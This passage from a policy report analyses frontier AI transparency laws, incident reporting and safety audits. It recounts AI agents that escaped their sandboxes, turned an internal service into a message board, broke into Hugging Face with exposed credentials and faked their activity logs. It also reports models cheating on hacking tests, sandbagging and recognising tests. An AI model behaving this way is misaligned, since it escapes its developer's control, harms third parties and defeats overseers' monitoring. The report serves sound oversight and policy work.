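| Test result | Marlow 3 crossed the threshold; an outside laboratory ran a third of the tests | The steps at which the model helped most | Nothing further |
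| Weight security | Two people must approve any copying of weights; specialists attempt a break-in every year | Server locations and monitoring tools | Nothing further |
| Release decision | Customers get access through Marlow's servers, with a filter on biology questions | How the filter recognises a dangerous question | Nothing further |
| Internal use | The method by which Marlow assesses the risk | Nothing | A stronger, unreleased model has crossed the hacking threshold, and 300 employees can use it |
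| Ownership | Marlow's name on the state's list of developers | Nothing | A foreign investment fund owns 8% |

The public learns that Marlow 3 is dangerous enough to need strong protection, and roughly what that protection is, but nothing about the stronger model, which a thief would want more. State officials know that the stronger model exists, but under the laws, they do not automatically receive the passages Marlow redacted from its public documents. The FRONTIER Act would require Marlow to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies.

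Some important facts may go unreported. Suppose the specialists reached the weights during last year's attempted break-in. SB 53 requires Marlow to describe its security practices, including the annual test, but the company may not have to tell anyone that it failed unless its framework treats the test as an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its statements about the practices must still be honest, because the state laws forbid materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A regime concerned with theft should require developers to report the results of security tests as well as describe the tests, at least in the confidential filings.

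### Whether reports help attackers

A thief could learn from a detailed report where the weights are and how the company guards them. A terrorist could learn which questions get past a filter, and a competitor could learn how to build the next model. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, could use published details to evade the company's monitoring.

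The laws address this objection by letting developers redact. Under SB 53, a company may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the full text for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The federal bill would also allow redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", which would cover how a filter works.

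Redaction works well for operational details, since the public can judge a promise to require two approvals without knowing where the servers are. It works less well for the main findings, because thieves can learn which weights are worth stealing from a report that a model has crossed a biology threshold, yet hiding that result would make the report useless. The extra danger is small for a model on sale, because a thief can sign up and test it. It would be larger for unreleased models, which is a good reason to keep the internal-use summaries confidential. But an office that collects these summaries from every large developer becomes an attractive target itself, and the state laws include little about its security beyond requiring it to restrict access and protect the reports.

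Redaction can also remove evidence that readers need. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had invited the review, then redacted much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

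No law required that review, but Anthropic's reasons were of a kind that SB 53 allows. The company's worry about a roadmap is a fair non-proliferation argument, but a company can use the same argument to keep almost any embarrassing detail from the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. Some information, such as how an internal model is related to the company's products, could also become public after a short delay. The federal bill follows the same approach by requiring companies to send officials the full text. This is the better rule because someone outside the company can then judge whether each redaction was necessary.

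### Models below the threshold

All these American duties depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post on how companies might measure and limit the pace of AI progress. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the post disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so the threshold now misses models that the laws' drafters surely meant to cover.

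The laws count computation cumulatively, which helps a little. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just short of the threshold. If the company later improves the same model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model.

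Counting the second stage makes sense because it can add a great deal of ability. In a comparison by Kaplan, reported by IT之家, the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but they scored 130 and 140 on a general index of capability. However, cumulative counting covers no extra models if Kaplan's figures already include both stages. The count also restarts at zero when a company trains a new model from scratch by a more efficient method. And the definition does not mention the computation a company uses to run a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability.

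The revenue test in the state laws and the spending test in the FRONTIER Act do not solve the problem, even though Anthropic is clearly a large AI developer. Both tests apply only to a company that is already a frontier developer, so they narrow the group that the computing threshold defines. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan's "most" implies that Anthropic has trained at least one. But the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, and only those models require a transparency report. Its smaller models, which may be just as capable, are exempt from both requirements.

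For now, this affects legal enforcement more than public disclosure. Anthropic published system cards for several of its 2026 models, including smaller ones such as Haiku 5.5. But a company could stop publishing system cards for models below the threshold without breaking SB 53, and the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models.

The federal bill would make the problem harder to correct. It tells the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that captures dangerous models and to account for more efficient training, which suggests that the threshold should fall over time. Yet it allows the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold. Because the bill also overrides state law on the same subject, California could not set a lower one. The EU is in a better position because its presumption starts at 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can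 designate models below that level.

A simple fix would be to apply the company test alone. Any company that had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years would then have to report on all its most capable models, however little computation each had needed. A company-level test suits these reports because they cover weight security and internal use, which depend largely on how a company is run. It would still miss a small company that reached the frontier cheaply, so legislators would also need a capability test. They could use Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier, although a company might not know it was covered until it had trained the model.

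### How fully developers have complied

After eleven months, there is little evidence about whether companies comply with SB 53. The quarterly summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies file them or whether the contents are useful. The frameworks are public, and the best evidence so far is about how companies change them.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions, and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. In 64% of material changes, the company's account did not identify both the specific commitment that had changed and the direction of the change. In 30%, it did not mention even the general subject. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed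 a commitment, and companies left 70% of these unexplained, compared with 52% of improvements.

An AI system did most of the coding of these changes, and no second person independently checked it, although repeated runs largely agreed. The sample also includes revisions from before the law took effect. The 64% does not measure how often companies broke the law, because SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list what it changed. A developer could lower a security standard and still comply by writing one paragraph about streamlining its policy.

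Developers vary widely in how they disclose revisions. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of recent revisions to its main safety policy, so a reader can see every altered word. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. In nine cases, developers changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label and added no new identifier.

Anthropic's record under the new laws is mixed. It keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its promise there to justify material changes within 30 days closely follows SB 53. It published four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, each with an itemised list of changes. But it removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the lists against them. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every change, which would make it much harder for them to weaken their promises about weight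 security unnoticed.

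## Reporting of thefts, accidents and loss of control

Developers publish frameworks and transparency reports on a schedule or at a product launch. Thefts and accidents can happen between these publications, so the same laws also require developers to tell officials about certain events soon after learning of them. These reports are most valuable to a non-proliferation regime after a theft, because officials can't warn likely targets or look for the thief unless they know the model has been stolen.

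### Four kinds of incident

The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" in SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied the definition. It has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
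4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model, the state laws would not require the developer to report it until somebody was hurt. This is a serious gap for non-proliferation, because the capability has spread as soon as the thief has the weights.

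The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would close this gap by dropping the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. However, any unauthorised access to weights would count, so an engineer who opened the wrong file could in principle trigger an emergency report. The bill also does not define loss of control.

All these duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so even the federal bill would not require a report if someone stole one of them. California and Illinois merely encourage such reports.

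### Deadlines and recipients

| Instrument | Deadline | Start of the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
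| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 72 hours | Same as Illinois | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Act (EU) | "Without undue delay" | Not specified in the Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

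If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the American texts give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. SB 53 does not define discovery of an incident. A company that noticed strange traffic on its network could say it had discovered only an anomaly, and investigate for weeks before the 15 days began. The Illinois wording makes such a delay harder to justify, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the clock. The New York text gives two starting points and does not specify which applies when they fall on different dates. The 24-hour deadlines all run from discovery, so an Illinois company that only suspects a deadly incident has three days to report it.

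In the EU, the reporting duty covers "serious incidents" involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a report must also describe possible corrective measures. The Code of Practice adds commitments for its signatories. The European Commission published a template in November 2025 to help companies meet these commitments, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

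### What officials and the public learn

An initial report under the state laws can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description, and the reporting forms also have a place to say whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may send a fuller account later but doesn't have to, although New York's new office can require more information by regulation.

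The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may pass them to other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The public will learn of incidents mainly through annual summaries of anonymised, combined figures. These begin by 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act would start federal ones in 2028. Because so few companies are large enough to build frontier models, a summary will either reveal little or make it easy to guess which company had the incident.

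### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account.

The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access. They could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent used Artifactory to leave a note for other agents, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May an agent had exploited the service to send requests to the open internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and security staff rebuilt it. The people leading that response did not know about the message board.

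OpenAI then resumed a hacking test called ExploitGym without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks, most of them copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, began to look for answers elsewhere. They regained internet access by 8 July and found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. The next day they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown flaws. They then collected more credentials and some private data.

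Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders. It disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company linked its model to the attack on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its later timeline puts the alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement. A spokesperson said OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

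### Whether the laws required a report

SB 53 was the only one of the American laws in force. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation.

The harm-based categories clearly do not apply, because nobody was injured, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and neither company described a theft of model weights. The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine element by element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research strengthens the case for deception. It found that agents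 had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

The exclusion in SB 53 covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED reported that it applies to the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test, ExploitGym, measures skill at hacking.

The hardest element to judge is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the limited damage too far from mass casualties or enormous losses to qualify. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both, though not at the scale the definition requires. A company's lawyers could argue the point for weeks, which makes it a poor test of whether an emergency report is required.

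The answer would have been just as uncertain under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same definition. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company are out of their developer's control on any ordinary reading. But OpenAI wrote of models approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests that a company might dispute whether such an incident counts as loss of control.

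If the label applied, the report would have been due by 23 July at the latest, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The bill would have made a real difference only if the internet access in late May already counted as loss of control. Officials would then have learned of that access about six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI could have replied that one team's observations did not give the company a reasonable belief. A law should state whose knowledge starts the reporting period, and the sensible choice is any employee responsible for safety or security.

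It is also unclear how EU law applies to the incident. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. This fits the unreleased research model, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exemption would be harder to claim for any model already on sale. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

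### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The message board incident in May was one, as is an attempted theft of weights that a company stops in time. The state laws cover near misses only if they meet every condition of the deception category. The FRONTIER Act would cover some breakouts, but not an attempted theft in which the thief failed to reach the weights.

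Near misses are useful because they show which safeguards are failing while there is still time to fix them. Nuclear regulators collect reports of minor events for the same reason. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure. They argue that the law can require more of these reports because they are short.

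There are two good objections to requiring these reports. Officials could receive hundreds of trivial reports and miss the important one, and a company that has to report every problem it finds has a reason to stop looking. To address the second objection, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot escape reporting by testing less, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They would also allow more time to report events that need no immediate response.

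It would probably be best to set different deadlines for serious and minor incidents. A confirmed theft or a model's escape onto the internet would require a brief notice within 72 hours, with details to follow. Failed attacks and smaller lapses could go into the quarterly summaries that large developers already send. This would keep minor incidents from crowding out urgent reports, although officials would still need enough staff to read the summaries.

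### A theft discovered months later

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an intruder copies the weights of the unreleased model at Marlow AI, the imaginary company from the specimen report. On 1 June an engineer finds a large unexplained transfer in old logs. On 20 June investigators confirm that the weights were stolen.

Marlow has nothing to report under the state laws. If criminals used the model a year later and people were hurt, Marlow would have to report only after it learned of the injuries and connected them to the theft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would be due on 4 June if the transfer alone supported a reasonable belief, and otherwise on 23 June.

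Even the earlier date is three months after the theft. Open-weight models have matched closed ones within two to eight months of release, so the warning could come after much of the period in which the thief has an unusual advantage. No reporting deadline can fix this, because the delay occurs before the developer discovers the theft. The laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but set no standard for how quickly they should detect a theft.

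### The problem of definition

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law modelled on the state ones. Khan warns that legislators may be repeating a mistake made with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Congress passed that act in 2022, but four years later, Khan writes, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Khan expects the same problem with the phrase "critical safety incident".

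One reply is that the states wrote their definition into the statutes, so it applies without years of rulemaking, but the first major test showed that a settled definition can still exclude important events. A better reply is that there are very few companies. The cyber law has to work for a great many firms across many industries, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and a regulator could resolve most doubtful cases in a phone call. Companies might also report more readily when in doubt if doing so carried no legal penalty. The European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

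These replies are weakest for loss of control. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure it, and the FRONTIER Act's list of required regulations does not include one defining it. Legislators could instead name observable events, such as a model gaining internet access, credentials or computing power that its developer had withheld, a test that OpenAI's agents would have met in May.

### When a company does not report

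Officials may never hear of a hidden theft unless an employee tells them. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

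Illinois has similar rules, and requires the company to update the employee who complained every month on its investigation. The company must also share complaints with its directors and officers at least quarterly, except with anyone accused in a complaint. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

The whistleblower protection applies only to covered employees, whom the Illinois General Assembly defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software service and notices odd messages in it might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

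The other limit comes from the definition of an incident. If a company has no duty to report a theft, its silence does not break the law, and an employee who goes to the attorney general has to show a specific and substantial danger to be protected. An OpenAI employee who reported the message board in May would have had difficulty showing this. Requiring companies to report thefts and breakouts without proof of injury would therefore also protect the people most likely to reveal them.

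## What a safety audit judges and what it can detect

When an outside auditor checks a developer's frameworks, reports and incident notices, the value of a favourable result depends on what standard the auditor applied and what evidence they saw.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, even if the developer follows them exactly. In June 2026, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act circulated a discussion draft in which licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in the U.S. House in July has separate rules for compliance and adequacy.

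| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large developers: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Very large developers: revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in three years |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
| Auditor | A competent third party | An independent verification organization (IVO) with a government licence |
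| Frequency | Once a year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Main findings | Whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations | Any failures or weaknesses, and the corrections needed |

A very large developer would need both. The compliance auditor would also examine the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

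Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028. Because the state sets no standard for frameworks, auditors will have little to measure a developer against except the developer's own promises. New York's act does not require audits. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and a developer could comply by describing a very limited role.

The July text of the federal bill would override the Illinois audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Trahan released a new summary on 19 November, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. It is unclear whether the Illinois audit would qualify as more protective, since the federal bill already includes a compliance audit.

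### A weak framework followed exactly

Suppose Marlow AI, the imaginary company from earlier, has grown enough by 2030 to count as very large. Its framework still requires two approvals for every copy of the weights and a yearly break-in attempt by outside specialists. The compliance auditor picks 60 copying records at random and finds two approvals on each. The specialists' reports show that they made their attempt on schedule. Marlow has done what its framework requires, so it passes the audit.

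The IVO examines the same records but reports a serious weakness. Any of 900 engineers can give either approval, so two friends could copy the weights together. The specialists reached the weights in 2029 and again by the same route in 2030, because the framework included no commitment to fix what they found. The IVO recommends cutting the number of approvers to 20 and closing the route within a month.

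A developer can also fail the compliance audit while being safer than Marlow. A company that promised three approvals from a group of 20 people but repeatedly accepted two would break its framework, yet still guard its weights better than Marlow. A regime that audits only compliance therefore rewards developers for promising less. Zhu's study of framework revisions showed that developers already tend to weaken their promises.

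Compliance audits are still useful because they mainly check facts. Two auditors who count the approvals on the same 60 records should get the same answer, and a regulator can act on it without debating how much security is enough, a question an adequacy assessor has to address.

### The acceptable-risk standard

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but it is most naturally read as calling for a comparison of expected values.

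Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce benefits worth $30 billion a year and believes the worst plausible misuse would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of that misuse is 2% a year, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes. At 4%, the expected loss is $40 billion and it fails. Nobody has a reliable way to tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance of an event that has never happened. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, which IVOs would need to apply this standard reliably.

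An obvious objection is that the bill asks private bodies to make subjective judgements with large consequences. Each IVO would use the methods in its own plan, and two competent IVOs could disagree about the same company. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of independent verification, sees the flexibility as a strength. It argues that a single public standard, with competing organizations free to improve their methods, will keep up with the technology better than a test written into law. The bill limits the IVOs' discretion by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security approve each IVO's methods and set minimum requirements for assessments.

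Those limits only partly answer the objection. An IVO's staff may be able to judge how easily someone could steal a model's weights, but they have no special ability to forecast the model's benefits to medicine or the economy. How much risk the public should accept for those benefits is also a political question. It would be better for Congress or the Under Secretary to set the tolerable level of risk and for IVOs to judge whether a company stays within it.

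Another weakness of the standard is that it allows developers to take more risk with more useful models. If the imaginary model's benefits rose to $100 billion a year, even a 9% annual chance of the trillion-dollar disaster would pass. This matters for non-proliferation because a developer could then leave a known hole in its weight security, even though closing it might cost very little and wouldn't reduce the model's benefits. The bill should also require any precaution that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

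### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors may both report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks testing a single product and the other spent a year inside the company. To help readers tell such findings apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

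| Level | Scope and duration | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; the company's own statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices; at least several months | Partial access to the models' internals; samples of test logs; decision records; interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
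| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | Full access to models and records; continuous monitoring; an account of how the company uses its computing power | The company conducted no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company; continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

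An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it operates. The audit can reveal a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a policy and the documents meant to support it. It will usually miss an ability that only skilled testers can bring out, and it reveals little about the company's other models.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers first-hand. It can discover that a company published only its favourable test results, or that staff routinely ignore a written rule. Statistical comparisons can confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that nobody is actively lying. Brundage and colleagues think audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can reveal mistakes but are less likely to reveal fraud.

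AAL-3 should reveal most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. A very sceptical outsider would still not rely on it when the stakes were extremely high. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, including treaties between rival states. Auditors at that level would even take apart hardware samples to look for tampering.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents turned an internal software service into a message board. An AAL-1 audit of one of the company's products would almost certainly have missed the board. An AAL-2 auditor might have learned of it by asking for recent incidents or interviewing the team that had noticed it. An AAL-3 auditor, with continuous access to internal messages about safety, would have had a good chance of seeing reports about the board as they came in.

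Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Technical feasibility is a greater obstacle than cost. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

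The FRONTIER Act doesn't use these levels. Its compliance audit, with access to records and staff, looks most like AAL-2. The IVO's ongoing assessment has some features of AAL-3, but the bill does not explicitly require the accounting of computing power that an auditor would need to rule out a secret training run. An IVO could therefore say much more about how a company guards its declared models than about whether it has undeclared ones.

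### What a capability test can show

Auditors at every level rely partly on tests of what a model can do. A test is useful only if it measures the ability in question and resembles real use. For example, a set of virology questions may measure recall of textbook facts, when the danger is that the model could give practical help with laboratory work.

Test scores can be too high because models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others probed the testing software. More capable models did not cheat more often. A setup error had made one test impossible to solve, and during that test a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI treats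 its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its detection methods may miss some.

If a test overstates a model's abilities, the company may waste money guarding a weak model too closely. Understating them is more dangerous, because the company may leave a powerful model poorly protected. A score can come out too low because testers lack time or skill, or because they test only the public version with its safeguards on. A thief could remove those safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without them.

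A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model could do this because people instruct it to or because it chooses to, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A dishonest company could therefore instruct its model to sandbag in order to deceive an auditor. AAL-2 auditors would look for sandbagging, partly by studying the model's internals, but Brundage and colleagues count it among the behaviours that are hard to detect.

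Even without cheating or sandbagging, an auditor who finds no danger has not shown that there is none. One working attack proves that a model can produce an attack, but repeated failures just limit how high its success rate is likely to be. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3%, since (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

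Low success rates matter in hacking because an attacker can often try again easily. A model that succeeds 1% of the time in an audit would produce about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, assuming the attacker is no better than the auditor at getting results from it. The same rate would be much less useful to someone who had to spend weeks in a laboratory on each attempt.

The auditor should therefore conclude "we found no evidence that the model can do this" and describe how hard it tried to find some. When securing a model's weights, a developer can sensibly assume the model has every ability the auditor could not rule out, but applying the same rule to releases would keep many harmless models off the market.

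### Models that recognise tests

An AI model that suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release model that, in 96% of cases, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

That figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour. A model that was equally suspicious in tests and in ordinary use would behave the same way in both, and its test results would still be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour. The results mislead when the model can tell a test from real work and behaves differently as a result.

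OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that compared how models behaved in tests and in real use. The models often reasoned about what a test was for, yet they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when they suspected a test. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help an auditor rank models even though they did not give an accurate rate of bad behaviour. This is one developer's finding about one kind of behaviour, and OpenAI accepts that test awareness can bias results in either direction.

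A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence about its behaviour more than evidence about its abilities. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the exercise. If it declines to steal a password while it suspects a test, the auditor learns little about what it would do if it believed the password was real. Ability matters more than behaviour for the risk that terrorists misuse a stolen model, but the two matter equally for the risk that a model escapes or helps someone take its own weights.

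More realistic tests help, but each generation of models gets better at noticing what is artificial about the tests. Auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, or ask it afterwards what it did, but neither method is dependable. In AISI's cheating study, some models wrote almost nothing about the steps in question, and models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked.

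### Auditing the company as well as the model

An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An auditor can avoid this problem by examining the developer's security, records and decisions, including which employees can open the weight files. Such an examination can also find dangers that no model test would reveal.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the company. The auditor may have examined the safest model while the company runs a riskier one internally. A model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe once the company connects it to other software. And a company may protect the service its customers use very well while leaving its training systems exposed. Exposed training systems matter most for theft. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

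Researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI looked for weaknesses of this kind, using engineering methods developed for aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. They modelled a typical developer from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The documents named a role that could approve the temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw it. The companies may have assigned that job privately, which an auditor with access to staff could quickly check.

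The research also covered how companies supervise the AI agents that write their software. OpenAI has another AI model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives roughly half an hour later, so a warning can come after a change has already gone into the company's code. Human reviewers also tend to accept an agent's explanation of its work. Over time, staff grant more exceptions to access rules and delete alarms that have never caught anything. Each decision may be reasonable, but an auditor can see the overall decline in supervision by comparing this year's exceptions with last year's.

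Records and interviews can also mislead auditors, because people recognise an audit even more easily than models do, and a company can tidy its files and prepare its staff. Some records now come from AI agents, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face attack. Auditors should therefore prefer logs that the agents cannot edit. Even from perfect records, an auditor cannot learn what an untested model is able to do. As with capability tests, a successful break-in test is stronger evidence than a failed one, which shows only that the team could not reach the weights with its own time and methods.

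### Findings that go out of date

Suppose Marlow's compliance auditor examines the company's conduct during 2030 and reports at the end of March 2031. Marlow publishes the report 30 days later, the latest date the FRONTIER Act would allow. If the next report follows the same timetable, the public will rely on this one until the end of April 2032, when its evidence will be 16 to 28 months old. At the pace open-weight models have been catching up, many of the abilities Marlow was guarding in 2030 would be freely available by then.

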